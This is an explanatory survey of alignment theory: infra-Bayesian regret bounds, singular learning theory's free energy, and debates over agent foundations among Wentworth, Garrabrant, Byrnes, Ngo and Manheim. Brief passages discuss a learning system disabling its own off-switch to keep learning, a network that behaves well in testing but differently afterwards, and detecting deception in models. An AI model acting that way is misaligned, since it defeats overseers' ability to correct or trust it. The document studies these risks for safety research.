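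The claim won't help anyone predict what a network will do in an unfamiliar situation until someone can describe the prior that suits deep learning. Kosoy said in an interview with Will Petillo that nobody has a mathematical description of the patterns that neural networks can learn. Theorists have proved that learning is infeasible for some data, even when the network could represent the right answer. Networks nevertheless succeed with text, images and sound, so Kosoy infers that the real world has some general property that makes it learnable. She suggests that this property may be the way the world divides into parts, and into events on different scales of space and time.

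Irreversible mistakes are a further difficulty. Suppose action A leads to permanent success and action B to permanent failure in one possible world, and the reverse is true in another. An agent that starts out not knowing which world it is in cannot guarantee low regret in both. Most known regret bounds assume there are no such traps, so the agent can safely try everything. Kosoy proved a bound without that assumption for a system that can hand control to a human. The system takes only actions it is fairly confident the human might take, and it hands over control less often as it learns. The proof assumes that the human never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action.

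Even a world with no traps can be very slow to learn. A machine might reward its user only for typing the right password of 40 ones and zeros. The machine is easy to describe, because the description only has to include those 40 digits, but there are about a trillion passwords to try. So a bias towards simple worlds, which is the basis of AIXI's reasoning, isn't enough to ensure that an agent learns quickly.

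### When no hypothesis is true

A learning problem is non-realisable when the true world is not among the learner's hypotheses. Every practical agent faces this problem because it can only use hypotheses it has the computing power for. Kosoy treats Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, as a special case. A player may take the first box or both. The first box holds either nothing or a million dollars, and the second holds a thousand. A predictor has put the million in the first box only if it predicted that the player would take just that box. It makes this prediction by simulating the player, who therefore cannot simulate it.

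To show how infra-Bayesianism deals with this, Kosoy described on AXRP (2021) a world consisting of an endless string of ones and zeros, in which every odd-numbered digit is zero. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must also give probabilities for the even-numbered digits, and if no computer could generate those digits, every hypothesis the agent can run will be wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can include every distribution that gets the odd-numbered digits right, and so make no prediction about the others. According to Kosoy, agents that reason this way act optimally in problems like Newcomb's.

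This is a more realistic account of a limited mind than AIXI, but it does not yet describe neural networks. Kosoy described three ways it might become useful. Someone might develop a theory of deep learning, or at least some well-supported conjectures, that could be combined with her theory. Researchers might instead use her theory to invent new algorithms that they understand from the start. If neither happens, engineers might design practical systems by analogy with simple ones that have proofs, as they did with deep Q-learning, which copies a simpler, well-understood algorithm but uses a neural network. The first route would satisfy Dewey's demand for contact with real systems, but the second would do so only if companies adopted the new algorithms. The third would give engineers ideas but no guarantee. Kosoy also told Petillo that researchers in singular learning theory are in much closer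 contact with experiments than she is.

### What singular learning theory predicts

Training a large neural network finds one of an enormous number of settings that fit the training data perfectly but behave differently on almost everything else. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) describes networks trained to multiply the elements of a mathematical group. The networks use different parts of the group's structure depending on the random numbers they start from, though all of them may get the training examples right. Which solution training finds matters for safety because a network that behaves well during testing may behave differently afterwards.

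Singular learning theory explains which solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer. If a network has only two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, and its error is *a*² + *b*², only one setting is perfect. The settings with an error below some small amount fill a disc around it. If the error is *a*²*b*² instead, every setting in which either number is zero is perfect, and the nearly perfect settings fill a region shaped like a cross. When the permitted error is reduced by a factor of 100, the disc loses 99% of its area, but the cross loses a little under 90%.

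Watanabe's learning coefficient, written λ, measures how quickly the volume of nearly perfect settings shrinks as the permitted error ε decreases. The volume is roughly proportional to ε to the power λ, where λ is 1 for the disc and ½ for the cross. When λ is low, a great many settings do almost equally well, and in this sense the solution is simple.

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting and adjusts these probabilities as it sees examples. After *n* examples, it can hardly distinguish settings whose average errors differ by less than about 1/*n*. The share of settings that close to the best one is about *n* to the power −λ, and taking minus the logarithm of this share gives λ log *n*. The learner's preference among regions of settings then depends on a quantity called the free energy:

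F ≈ *n*L + λ log *n*

Here L is the average loss, or error, per example at the best setting in the region, and log is the natural logarithm. The learner gives most of its probability to the region with the lowest F. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues call this internal model selection because the choice is between solutions inside a single network.

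Suppose one such solution, model A, has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 50. Another, model B, is slightly less accurate, with a loss of 0.101, but much simpler, with a λ of 5.

| Training examples | F for A | F for B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,460.5 | 1,056.1 | B, overwhelmingly |
| 600,000 | 60,665.2 | 60,666.5 | A, by very little |
| 1,000,000 | 100,690.8 | 101,069.1 | A, overwhelmingly |

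With 10,000 examples, A's greater accuracy reduces its free energy by only 10, while its greater complexity adds about 414. The benefit of accuracy grows in proportion to the number of examples, but the complexity penalty grows only with its logarithm, so A overtakes B at about 600,000 examples. The learner's behaviour in unfamiliar situations could then change abruptly, even though its average error on familiar ones has improved by only 0.001. Someone who knew only the two losses would expect the learner to choose A from the start.

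Unlike Solomonoff induction in Dewey's example, the formula uses quantities that belong to a particular network and its data. It also helps explain why large networks can do well on new data, since λ can be far smaller than the number of parameters would suggest. However, Watanabe's theorem, as Levine states it, assumes that the network can represent the true source of the data exactly. Infra-Bayesianism drops this assumption, which is called realisability. Neither theory is therefore as realistic as its supporters want a theory of learning to be.

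### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Nobody trains a large network by Bayesian methods, because the calculation is far too big. Gradient descent starts from one setting and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error, so it has to get from A to B step by step, while a Bayesian learner compares them directly. The theory still lacks a proof that the solutions gradient descent reaches are the ones with low free energy. Levine calls this a central open question.

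Chen and colleagues say that a Bayesian jump from one solution to another need not have a counterpart in training, because the two solutions may be far apart or separated by settings with high error. In their very small network, they found one Bayesian jump that they never saw gradient descent make. But they conjecture that whenever training jumps between two solutions, there is also a Bayesian jump between them.

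Randomness in training is the main reason to expect some connection. Engineers usually calculate each change from a small random batch of examples, so the network's settings fluctuate randomly as its error falls. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which this process would eventually visit settings about as often as a modified Bayesian learner would favour them. The steps and batches must be small, and the pattern of the fluctuations must change slowly from one setting to another. The result also applies only once the process has settled down, and real training may stop long before that. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) derives a different correction, in which the probability of a region of settings also depends on how easily training can get into it.

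Larsson made some progress on the missing step in August 2026 with *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, which studies a process that moves downhill with random jitter and has already reached a perfect fit. One case of Larsson's simplest example has two adjustable numbers, *x* and *y*, and an error of *x*⁴*y*². The fit is perfect along two crossing lines, *x* = 0 and *y* = 0. The error rises more gently around the line *x* = 0, which has the lower λ. A process that starts on the line *y* = 0 should drift towards the crossing, where there is more room to move without raising the error, and then stay on the line *x* = 0 for good. Larsson's more general result suggests that jitter carries training towards simpler solutions, as singular learning theory would lead one to hope.

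The result has limits that matter for real networks. Larsson works out what the motion should be when the steps are very small, but does not prove that the process converges to it. The jitter must be equally strong in every direction, which is not generally true of training on random batches. The error must also be a very smooth function of the settings, which excludes networks with some common components. The data are fixed, whereas Watanabe's theorem describes what happens as the number of examples grows.

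Researchers can currently use the free-energy formula as a guide to which solutions to look for, but not as a guarantee that training will avoid a dangerous one. Gradient descent could still get stuck at a solution that a Bayesian learner would almost certainly reject. Modern systems also learn by reinforcement, so the examples they see depend on what they do. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning and studies the geometry of regret, the quantity central to Kosoy's work.

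### The objection from architecture and training data

Some critics think the newer theorists have not changed direction enough. One commenter on Wentworth's essay, who claimed no expertise, complained that Kosoy's and Wentworth's programmes would look the same if language models had never been invented. The theories are meant to apply whatever a network's design, training data or learning algorithm, and the commenter thought this almost certainly made them useless for the systems that will matter. The commenter argued that for every simple model that captures a complicated system, a great many similar ones don't, and that researchers can tell them apart only through experiments. The commenter did not fully stand by this argument and admitted that it was somewhat unfair.

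The commenter's best example concerns natural abstractions. Temperature, pressure and entropy are as good candidates as any for concepts that every mind should discover, yet nobody had correctly formalized them in 1600. If human brains have been much the same for 200,000 years, people lacked correct formal versions of these concepts for about 99.8% of that time. What a mind learns therefore depends on its education as well as on the world. Someone looking for a particular concept inside an AI system needs to know that the system has learned it, and a theorem about minds in general may not show that.

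A defender replied that researchers who work directly on language models need general concepts too. If they find activity related to deception inside a model, the model might be planning to deceive someone, or it might be thinking about another agent that deceives people. To distinguish the two, researchers need an account of what deception is, and such an account would not be specific to one kind of network. Kosoy also wants a general theory because today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to AGI, and because the theory should cover humans, so that an AI system could use it to learn their values. She also argues that experimenters who follow a trend without a theory will not see where it is about to break.

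The objection has less force against singular learning theory. Its terms λ and L depend on both the network's design, which affects which settings behave alike, and the data, which affects which settings fit. The general formula stays the same, but researchers have to estimate its terms for each network separately.

Some general theorems also apply to any system that performs well, however it works inside. Levine describes one by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which uses regret. For example, an agent might choose between two treatments, the first of which works only in patients with a hidden condition and the second only in patients without it. An experimenter varies the probability that the patient has the condition and watches which treatment the agent chooses. If the agent switches from the second treatment to the first when the probability reaches 40%, it must expect the same number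 of cures from each at that point. It must therefore think the first treatment is one and a half times as effective in patients with the condition as the second is in patients without it.

Richens and Everitt proved that experiments of this kind can recover an approximate model of cause and effect from any agent whose regret stays low across enough changes to its surroundings. The experimenter must know the agent's goal and assume that the agent's decision does not alter the conditions that determine its score. The theorem would apply to a neural network that met these conditions, so a theory can apply to real systems without mentioning architecture. But the theorem doesn't show where the network stores its model of the world, or whether it stores one in any recognisable form. If the goal is also unknown, nobody can recover both the goal and the model without further assumptions, because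 many different pairs of goal and model would produce the same behaviour.

### Byrnes's doubts about Kosoy's framing

Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, admires Kosoy's research and wants it to continue, but suspects it leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Kosoy states a property that would make an AI system safe, then looks for algorithms that provably have it. One such property is that the system should not make things worse, judging by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had carried on alone.

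Byrnes describes an algorithm that Kosoy designed to have this property. The user and the system share a keyboard, and the user regularly reports how likely she thinks she is to succeed at her task. At first the system mostly watches. Later it may take over for an hour. It then randomly picks, say, five things the user might have done and does the one that should leave her most hopeful. If the user alone would have had at most a 1% chance of disaster in that hour, the system has at most a 5% chance, because it can cause a disaster only if at least one of the five options is disastrous. It takes over only when it can show that the expected benefit outweighs this extra risk.

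Byrnes is uneasy about how easily such a proof would rule out familiar dangers. By its reasoning, the system would not disable its own off-switch, because that would earn a bad score and the regret bound guarantees a good one. Byrnes can't point to a mistake in this argument but suspects that it hides the difficulty. Kosoy replies that cryptographers argue in the same way. Their security proofs cover every attack that their assumptions allow, without having to list the attacks, and a great deal of hard work goes into those proofs.

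The more serious disagreement is about what a system needs to predict so well. To predict an essay built on an original idea, the system must have the idea before the user does and work out where it leads. Byrnes doubts that a learner could do this just by adjusting the probabilities of a list of hypotheses. He thinks it would have to learn as people seem to, by trying out lines of thought and being rewarded for the productive ones. A system that pursues understanding in this way has a goal of its own, and it might disable its off-switch to keep learning. Any proof that it will behave well would then have to deal directly with how its goals form.

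Kosoy agrees that an advanced learner would need something like rewards for thoughts, and says she is trying to formalise this. She says the danger would appear in her theory as a malign hypothesis among those the system considers. She denies assuming any particular kind of algorithm, because a regret bound is a standard an algorithm has to meet, not a description of how it works. This is a good reply to the charge that she has the wrong kind of system in mind, but she still has no proof for existing systems. By her own account, theorists can prove a bound for simple Q-learning but little about the deep version. Byrnes's prediction that they will fail until they study how a network acquires its goals remains untested.

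### A theory for networks that already exist

In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) proposes a different relation between the old research and modern AI. Christiano, who had worked on agent foundations, later argued for prosaic alignment, and Ngo thinks progress since then has borne out its assumption about how people would build AGI. But Christiano presented prosaic alignment as an alternative to understanding intelligence. Ngo thinks both Christiano and MIRI assumed that such an understanding would mainly be useful for building an aligned AGI from scratch.

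This left out the possibility that people might build an AGI before they understand intelligence, then use that understanding to align it. Ngo is now enthusiastic about agent foundations for this purpose. A theory can come after the machine it explains, as thermodynamics came after the steam engine. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares a theory of agents to concepts such as heat and entropy, which help people think about engines even without calculations.

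Ngo's proposal answers part of Dewey's objection, because the theory no longer has to serve as a blueprint, but Dewey's worry that the concepts might not fit remains. To use a theory of goals on a finished network, researchers must be able to tell whether the network has goals, and find or change them. They can't learn what a network is trying to do from a regret bound, which describes how well an agent performs, or from λ, which describes how many settings behave almost alike. Ngo's strategy therefore depends on a connection to the network's goals that neither line of research has made yet.

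The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has asked researchers to work on several of the missing pieces. AISI's *Learning Theory* notes that countless functions agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, and it describes building AGI without a theory of training as trial and error. It asks whether researchers could track λ during training and use it to predict when a model's abilities or honesty will suddenly change. It also asks what role randomness plays in gradient descent, and how much it matters that the training theorists model differs from the training engineers do.

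AISI wants guarantees for learning agents that could run on the hardware companies use for their largest models, not only for idealised agents. It asks for a prior that favours simple worlds and lets an agent calculate both good plans and bounds on its regret in a reasonable amount of time. Its examples of where to look come from Kosoy's work. The agenda lists this among the questions on which AISI knows of no earlier work, so AISI's interest is evidence that the problem matters to people outside the field, but not that anyone is close to solving it.

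## Whether the aim of removing confusion survived

MIRI's aim was deconfusion, but most of the field has since taken up other mathematics. That alone doesn't show that the aim has changed, because people can pursue the same aim with entirely different methods. But they can also keep using a name after giving up the aim, so the name doesn't show that the aim survived.

Ngo thinks alignment researchers in general began to justify their work differently. According to *What just happened?*, MIRI originally paid little attention to whether a project would advance safety more than it advanced AI's abilities. This test became much more important as effective altruism gained influence and people began to defend research directly by its expected consequences. Ngo thinks this change made them less rational, since almost anyone can imagine a future in which their own project helps. In 2021, Garrabrant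 and Wentworth had argued specifically about agent foundations and whether the two of them were doing the same thing.

### Bacteria and proofs

Wentworth had published a research plan whose first step was to "sort out our fundamental confusions about agency". Engineers who have put one satellite into orbit know which approximations are safe and which problems need attention when they launch the next. Wentworth thought nobody knew this about agents. His aim was close to what Soares meant by deconfusion, but he set a higher standard, because he held that anyone whose theory fails in practice is still confused. He wanted something like a thermometer for abstractions, which could measure whether a trained model has a concept of a tree.

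In the plan, Wentworth also criticised MIRI for asking slightly the wrong questions. MIRI had asked how to build an AGI with certain properties, such as values that stay the same when the system modifies itself. Wentworth wanted to understand agents of every kind, including cats, companies, markets and the bacterium E. coli. MIRI had spent years on agents that choose by searching for proofs about their own actions, like the one that takes the five-dollar bill. Wentworth wrote that nobody who wanted to know how a bacterium makes decisions would start with such agents.

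His other example was MIRI's work on tiling agents, which represented each agent as a formal system that proves things about its successor. Wentworth saw the beginnings of a theory of evolution in the same problem. In the simplest case, an agent makes exact copies of itself. Small variations in the copies are mutations, and a theorist can compare the theory's predictions with real organisms. He thought MIRI had chosen its version because it had in mind one kind of agent, an AI system with provable guarantees, and one use, preserving those guarantees when the system changes itself.

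Garrabrant disagreed. He divided MIRI's agent foundations research into three eras and named each after a researcher: Yudkowsky's from 2001 to 2013, Fallenstein's from 2014 to 2016, and his own from 2017. The people involved changed almost entirely from one era to the next, but he believed that all of them had pursued roughly the same target, agency in general, and that Wentworth was now pursuing it too. He thought this was because agency in general is a natural topic that different people arrive at independently, and not simply because each group had inherited the target from the last.

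Garrabrant even took the proofs as evidence for his view. He argued that real agents look nothing like proof-searchers, so a group that cared about one particular kind of agent would have rejected these models. MIRI kept them because it could say definite things about them and cared very little what an agent was made of. In his view, people who inferred that MIRI expected AI to run on formal logic had misunderstood its reasons. Garrabrant also thought that MIRI's papers made its ideas look more specific to AI than they were. He believed that the account of embedded agency he wrote with Demski had not mentioned AI until a colleague helped to edit it.

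His point about proofs is a good answer to people who think MIRI was betting on logical AI, but a weaker one to Wentworth, since a group that hoped to design a provably reliable machine would also have studied proofs. The claim that people reached the topic independently also has a problem. Garrabrant says he arrived at embedded agency by taking the problems MIRI already had and looking for the central reason to be interested in them. Someone who looks for a common reason behind a body of work will often find one, whether or not it guided the work. Garrabrant found the Fallenstein era the hardest of the three to fit to his account.

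### Wentworth's list

Wentworth accepted that some vision of a general theory had driven the research in all three eras, but he denied that finding it had been the main objective for most of that time. He went through MIRI's work to support this.

Yudkowsky's early essays, known as the Sequences, contain many ideas about agency, but most are about how people reason badly and how they might do better. Proof-based agents and tiling agents don't look like general models of agency either. Wentworth agreed that proofs were a reasonable way to avoid assumptions about what an agent is made of. But he thought these models were only another example for MIRI to use in working towards the theory, and that it already had enough examples. He said the same about MIRI's work on the "grain of truth" problem, which asks how agents reasoning about each other can all give some probability to the truth.

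Wentworth was less critical of logical induction, MIRI's 2016 treatment of logical uncertainty. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which others can bet. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited sum. Wentworth thought this standard probably belonged to a general theory and would apply even to a bacterium. But he doubted that it would reveal much about bacteria beyond what older theorems about consistent choice had already shown, and he thought it was mainly of interest for agents that reason about themselves.

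Embedded agency came closest to what Wentworth wanted, but he said Garrabrant had begun with MIRI's existing problems. He thought someone looking for a general theory would have collected every agent-like system they could think of and asked what the systems had in common. He also said that everything on the list was at least great work, and that MIRI's research had moved steadily closer to the general theory.

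The list shows that most of MIRI's work was on agents that reason about themselves. This means MIRI neglected the general theory only if such agents are a side issue. The example of the bacterium can't establish whether they are, because a theory of self-reference that doesn't apply to bacteria may have a different subject.

### How much depends on self-reference

Garrabrant suggested that the real disagreement was over which agents to study. Wentworth was perhaps studying agents in general, while MIRI studied the narrower class that can reflect on themselves. He said agent foundations had focused more on reflection in 2014 and had since shifted towards embeddedness and then abstraction. He did not sharply separate these topics in his own thinking, so he expected his work on abstraction to involve reflection more than Wentworth's would.

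Emmy shows how research on reflection could lead to research on abstraction. Her inability to model herself completely is a problem of reflection, but it arises because she is a small part of a large world. She needs short summaries that omit most of the detail and still let her reason reliably, and a theory of abstraction is meant to explain how such summaries are possible.

Wentworth accepted Garrabrant's suggestion. He too expected reflection to matter a great deal once AI systems start to improve themselves, but he thought it would be far easier to analyse after someone had worked out the parts of the theory that don't involve it. He admitted that the impossibility results in logic and computing were a good reason to expect otherwise. He said his research would have looked a lot more like MIRI's if he had begun by assuming that reflection was the main obstacle.

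Another participant asked whether Wentworth would see any progress if somebody solved all of MIRI's problems overnight. He said he would, because he thought nobody could solve them without a good deal of general theory. He would expect a solution to the tiling problem to fail in practice if it came without any such theory. But he could imagine the general theory advancing while the tiling problem stayed open, just as people might understand bacteria as agents before they fully understood humans.

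Garrabrant agreed, but he wasn't sure how different bacteria and humans are. A bacterium behaves as if a search had found the action that would be best for that same search to choose. This description already involves some self-reference, even though nothing inside the bacterium carries out the search. Wentworth replied that for both bacteria and humans, the self-reference lies in what natural selection rewards, but that humans also have a picture of the world that includes themselves.

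They agreed less about whether a theory of agency should explain how agents ought to behave or how they do behave. Garrabrant doubted that the two questions differ. Wentworth thought they do, and one of his examples was the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet. Suppose a woman can bet at even odds, as often as she likes, on a coin that she knows lands heads 60% of the time. She maximises her average winnings by staking all her money on heads every time, but after ten bets she has a 99.4% chance of having lost it all. The Kelly criterion tells her to stake 20% of her money each time. Demski had argued that rationality doesn't require her to follow this rule. In the long run, however, gamblers who follow it will almost certainly be richer than gamblers who always stake a much larger or smaller share of their money. Someone who wants to predict how successful gamblers behave should therefore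 know the rule.

Wentworth's more important example was that evolution and gradient descent tend to find good designs that occupy a lot of room among the possibilities, so that many small variations work about as well. A theory of ideal agents has no reason to prefer these to equally good designs that occupy very little room. Singular learning theory makes a similar idea exact for Bayesian learners with its coefficient λ. On this point, some of the newer work does have a different aim from MIRI's, because it tries to explain which minds training is likely to produce. Kosoy's regret bounds are closer to the older aim, because they set a standard for how well an agent should do.

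Garrabrant and Wentworth each endorsed the other's research, though Garrabrant thought MIRI's slow progress should make Wentworth somewhat less hopeful. Garrabrant said they would probably disagree about what to do after becoming less confused about agency, but he didn't expect this to have much effect on the first step of becoming less confused. Their exchange is good evidence that in 2021 two leading researchers, one at MIRI and one outside it, shared the aim of deconfusion. It is weaker evidence about people who came later with other training, whom neither man discussed.

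### The puzzles of agency

By 2023 some researchers were using the name "agent foundations" for much more than MIRI's kind of work. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, a written conversation about how to strengthen the field, Ammann, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) used the name for conceptual and formal work on agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. They stressed that this was broader than decision theory and logic.

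Nora Ammann wanted the field to apply a broad range of methods to a fairly narrow set of questions. Every scientific approach leaves out some detail, and nobody knows in advance which details of agency are safe to ignore, so it helps to have several that leave out different things. But Ammann had also seen people become absorbed in "the puzzles of agency" without being able to connect them to the risks from AI. Some ways of studying agency matter more for alignment than others, and Ammann thought researchers needed a clear signal from the alignment problem to guide them.

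Matt MacDermott agreed, and wondered whether agency was the right place to start, or whether it might be better to explain the basic problems of alignment to experts from other fields and let them decide if studying agency would help. Without that explanation, a busy newcomer could build a research programme on a mistake that many beginners in alignment would notice, such as assuming that a trained system's goal is whatever its training rewarded. MacDermott proposed sending junior alignment researchers to assist established scientists in subjects such as information theory and complexity science, so that they might look for a connection to alignment together.

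Gietelink Oldenziel wanted recruits who cared about alignment, believed it needed new theory and accepted that deep learning was important. He had met people who said they cared about alignment but used the word for whatever already interested them. Yet he thought academics would take up a problem only if it seemed tractable, interesting and, above all, suited to the methods they already had. This is sensible advice about recruitment, but it could produce the trouble Ammann described, because a field that attracts people through their methods will get some who care more about the method than the problem, along with a good range of methods.

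Some people had come for the mathematics much earlier. One, a research associate at MIRI in its early years, joined in the hope of working on decision theory, found less mathematics to enjoy than expected, and left the programme. A paper on cooperation between computer programs credits this person with its main result. In the paper, two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each program can read the other's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

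Both programs cooperate, although it looks as though neither could ever get started. The logician Martin Löb showed that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate, making the statement true. This reasoning can be formalized in the system, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

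Ngo regards this result as one of several from the early years that contain very deep insights, though he says nobody has yet built on them in a way that makes the depth obvious. The former associate, an early contributor, is more modest. In a 2026 reply to Ngo, the associate described agent foundations as "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, without much connection to aligning the AI systems that companies are now developing, and left it to others to decide whether the field deserved money or prestige. The associate loves the subject and dislikes overselling it, so this view is hard to dismiss as hostility. It also suggests that the original researchers didn't all share one aim.

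### Manheim's defence

David Manheim defended mathematical safety research in 2023, after the success of language models had led many people in AI safety to lose interest in mathematics. He thought the old inquiry continued in work that no longer looked like it, and argued that much of the safety research on machine learning was about problems that foundational research had identified years earlier.

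He also thought that regulation, human oversight and existing methods might keep roughly human-level systems under control for a decade or even two, but he did not expect them to be enough after that, for systems far more capable than people. He thought theorists could use that time, though he accepted that their work was unlikely to make AI systems safer within a few years and that it would be foolish to neglect more urgent research for it. But he saw little conflict between the two, because safety research on language models was no longer so short of money and not everyone suited to mathematical work was equally suited to machine learning.

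Two readers complained that Manheim had given no examples of foundational research that led to later work. He offered mechanistic interpretability, because much of it is meant to detect deception by future systems, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to behave wrongly in other situations. He connected goal misgeneralisation with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The same concern motivated quantilizers, a proposal from agent foundations for systems that pick at random from the better actions instead of always taking the one with the highest score.

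One reader objected that the early work on deception and Goodhart's law had been conceptual, and that it was not evidence about the value of mathematics. Manheim replied that almost all the work in agent foundations was what people had called mathematical AI research five to seven years before, and that the reader was free to call it foundational conceptual research instead.

His reply gives up the claim about mathematics but keeps a better one, that researchers who think hard about a confused concept can help engineers recognise a problem years later. The examples suggest this is true, and it is what deconfusion is for. They do not show that the later researchers also aim to remove confusion, since an engineer can learn from theorists to worry about deception and build a good detector without asking what deception is.

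### Ngo's case that alignment research lost the aim

Ngo argued that the aim had been lost in a 2026 essay, the one before *What just happened?* in the same series. Following Thomas Kuhn and other philosophers of science, he thinks science advances when new concepts link together and replace an older way of describing the world. Such concepts can come from experiments, mathematics or philosophy. Ngo says most alignment research no longer even aims to find them. He reports asking a senior alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic how to tell whether the company's alignment work was making progress. The researcher recommended using Anthropic's model, Claude, and seeing how aligned it was.

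Ngo thinks agent foundations is the only part of alignment research that consistently looks for new concepts, so it is the only part he would promote in general without worrying that it might do harm. He thinks some mechanistic interpretability could also lead to a scientific revolution, but he finds it hard to separate from work that might have other effects, such as making AI systems more capable.

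Ngo discloses that he now works in agent foundations, so readers could suspect him of promoting his own interests. He had been fairly dismissive of the field during his first five years in AI safety and took it up only two years before he wrote the essay, without a strong mathematical background. His judgment is somewhat more credible because it reversed his earlier opinion, but he was already working in the field when he compared it so favourably with the others.

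Ngo's history may also make the early aim of removing confusion look purer than it was. Wei Dai, who did early work on decision theory in the LessWrong community, replied that MIRI had for years planned to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team. Dai could not remember MIRI clearly retracting the plan until well after 2016. Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating this, and pointed out that the first step would have been to solve agent foundations. However, *What just happened?*, which Ngo wrote after this exchange, says that MIRI justified trying to build its own AGI by claiming that AI made with ordinary methods would probably be impossible to align.

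If Dai is right, MIRI wanted to understand agents partly so that it could build one. That would fit Wentworth's complaint that MIRI's questions were really about design. It would also mean that some people who now study agency in bacteria, markets and trained networks, with no plan to build anything, are closer to pure deconfusion than MIRI was.

### Which research counts as agent foundations

The judgment that only agent foundations kept the aim of removing confusion depends on what else people count as agent foundations. One reader of Ngo's essay considered several other lines of research fruitful: computational mechanics, singular learning theory, early work on multi-agent game theory, and attempts to define an agent with causal diagrams. The reader thought these were real advances, though not yet ready for use in AI systems.

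Ngo liked all four but did not accept that they counted against him. He said that at least the game theory and the causal work were agent foundations. None of the four was the kind of research people had promoted as prosaic alignment, and none required hands-on work with language models. He therefore took the list as clear evidence against the prosaic approach and moderate evidence for both agent foundations and mainstream learning theory, especially since prosaic alignment had received far more money and talent.

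MIRI's original usage would have excluded most of the list. One of its staff explained that "agent foundations" meant either the original agenda or the problems of embedded agency, which were mostly the same problems plus subsystem alignment. MIRI had adopted the name partly to distinguish this work from a separate machine learning agenda that it published in 2016. The field has shrunk under that definition, and most of the newer theorists are doing something else. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* defines the field broadly enough to include nearly all of them, so under its definition the field has grown.

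Researchers also disagree about where they belong. One mathematician defended agent foundations in the discussion of Manheim's essay but described their own mathematical work on AI safety as different from agent foundations. Later, a researcher at Timaeus, an organisation that uses singular learning theory to study neural networks, wrote that the ideas behind its interpretability work were just beginning to show how they might provide foundations for talking about the structure of agents. If they do, singular learning theory, which comes from statistics, will count as part of agent foundations by Ammann's standard, because researchers will be using it to answer the field's questions.

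Ngo claims that agent foundations is the only part of alignment research that consistently looks for new concepts. Singular learning theory and computational mechanics both supply new concepts for describing what a network has learned, which poses some difficulty for his claim however he classifies them. If they are outside agent foundations, the claim is hard to justify. The claim is safer if they are part of agent foundations, but then much of the newer mathematics belongs to the field that kept the aim of removing confusion. His complaint about the rest of alignment research could be right in either case.

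A more informative question is which confused concept a project would clarify. Shai and Riechers are trying to define "belief" for a machine that nobody designed to have beliefs. Wentworth is trying to define "concept". Singular learning theory exactly defines the simplicity of a trained network's solution, but it does not yet define "goal" or Soares's idea of "aiming" a system at a task.

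## Whether a simple general theory of agency exists to be found

Anyone who tries to define "goal" for trained networks, animals and companies alike assumes that a short theory can describe what they have in common. If it can, researchers can start with whichever part of the problem looks tractable and hope to work their way to the rest. Otherwise, MIRI's proof-searching agents and the ideal learners of the newer work may not be idealisations of anything that real agents share. Ngo raised this doubt in 2018, when he was still sceptical of agent foundations.

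### Momentum and fitness

Ngo used the name "realism about rationality" for a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can calculate with it and prove things about it. Biologists rely just as heavily on fitness, but none of them could write down a simple equation for a particular animal's fitness in terms of its other traits, because it depends on practically everything about the animal and its surroundings.

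Ngo listed beliefs that seem natural to people with this mindset. They tend to think that an ideal decision theory exists, and that a given body of evidence justifies one particular degree of confidence in a statement, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. They also think contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no visible harm. A friend told Ngo that accepting a contradiction in his moral views was like accepting that 51 is prime because it looks prime (it is 3 times 17). The friend thought such a contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if someone made his mind much more powerful. Ngo thought a far cleverer mind might still be a patchwork, and that there might be no single correct way to make his own mind more powerful.

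Ngo doubted these beliefs, though he didn't say all of them were false, mainly because human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest imitation anyone has built. He admitted that people cope with many tasks their ancestors never met, which suggests that intelligence has some general core. But animals can also thrive in new habitats, and that doesn't make fitness any easier to write down. He also didn't accept AIXI as the simple theory, since it works by brute force. Physics covers every organism too, but that doesn't make it a simple theory of biology.

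### An exact theory with messy inputs

Demski replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that this hardly affected the case for MIRI's research. Biologists have a theory of evolution even though fitness is messy, and he wanted a similar theory for agents.

The Price equation, which Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, brought into the discussion, shows what such a theory can be like. For a trait that offspring inherit exactly, it gives the change in the average from one generation to the next:

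Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of offspring, a bar marks an average, and the covariance measures how much the two vary together. Suppose half the aphids on a plant are 2 mm long and leave one cloned daughter each, while the other half are 4 mm long and leave three each. The covariance is 1 and the average number of daughters is 2, so the average length rises by half a millimetre, from 3 to 3.5. The equation is exact, but it doesn't explain why long aphids have more daughters, and a biologist still has to count the daughters to use it. Singular learning theory's formula for free energy likewise depends on estimated inputs.

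The participants argued for some time before noticing that they disagreed about what the sceptical position was. Demski thought it was that a theory of rationality would be about as good as the theory of evolution. Filan thought it was that such a theory could be no more precise than theories of liberalism or explanations of why England industrialised first. Demski rejected that position too. Filan himself expected a theory of limited reasoners to be about as neat as electromagnetism, which engineers can apply only after measuring the properties of their materials.

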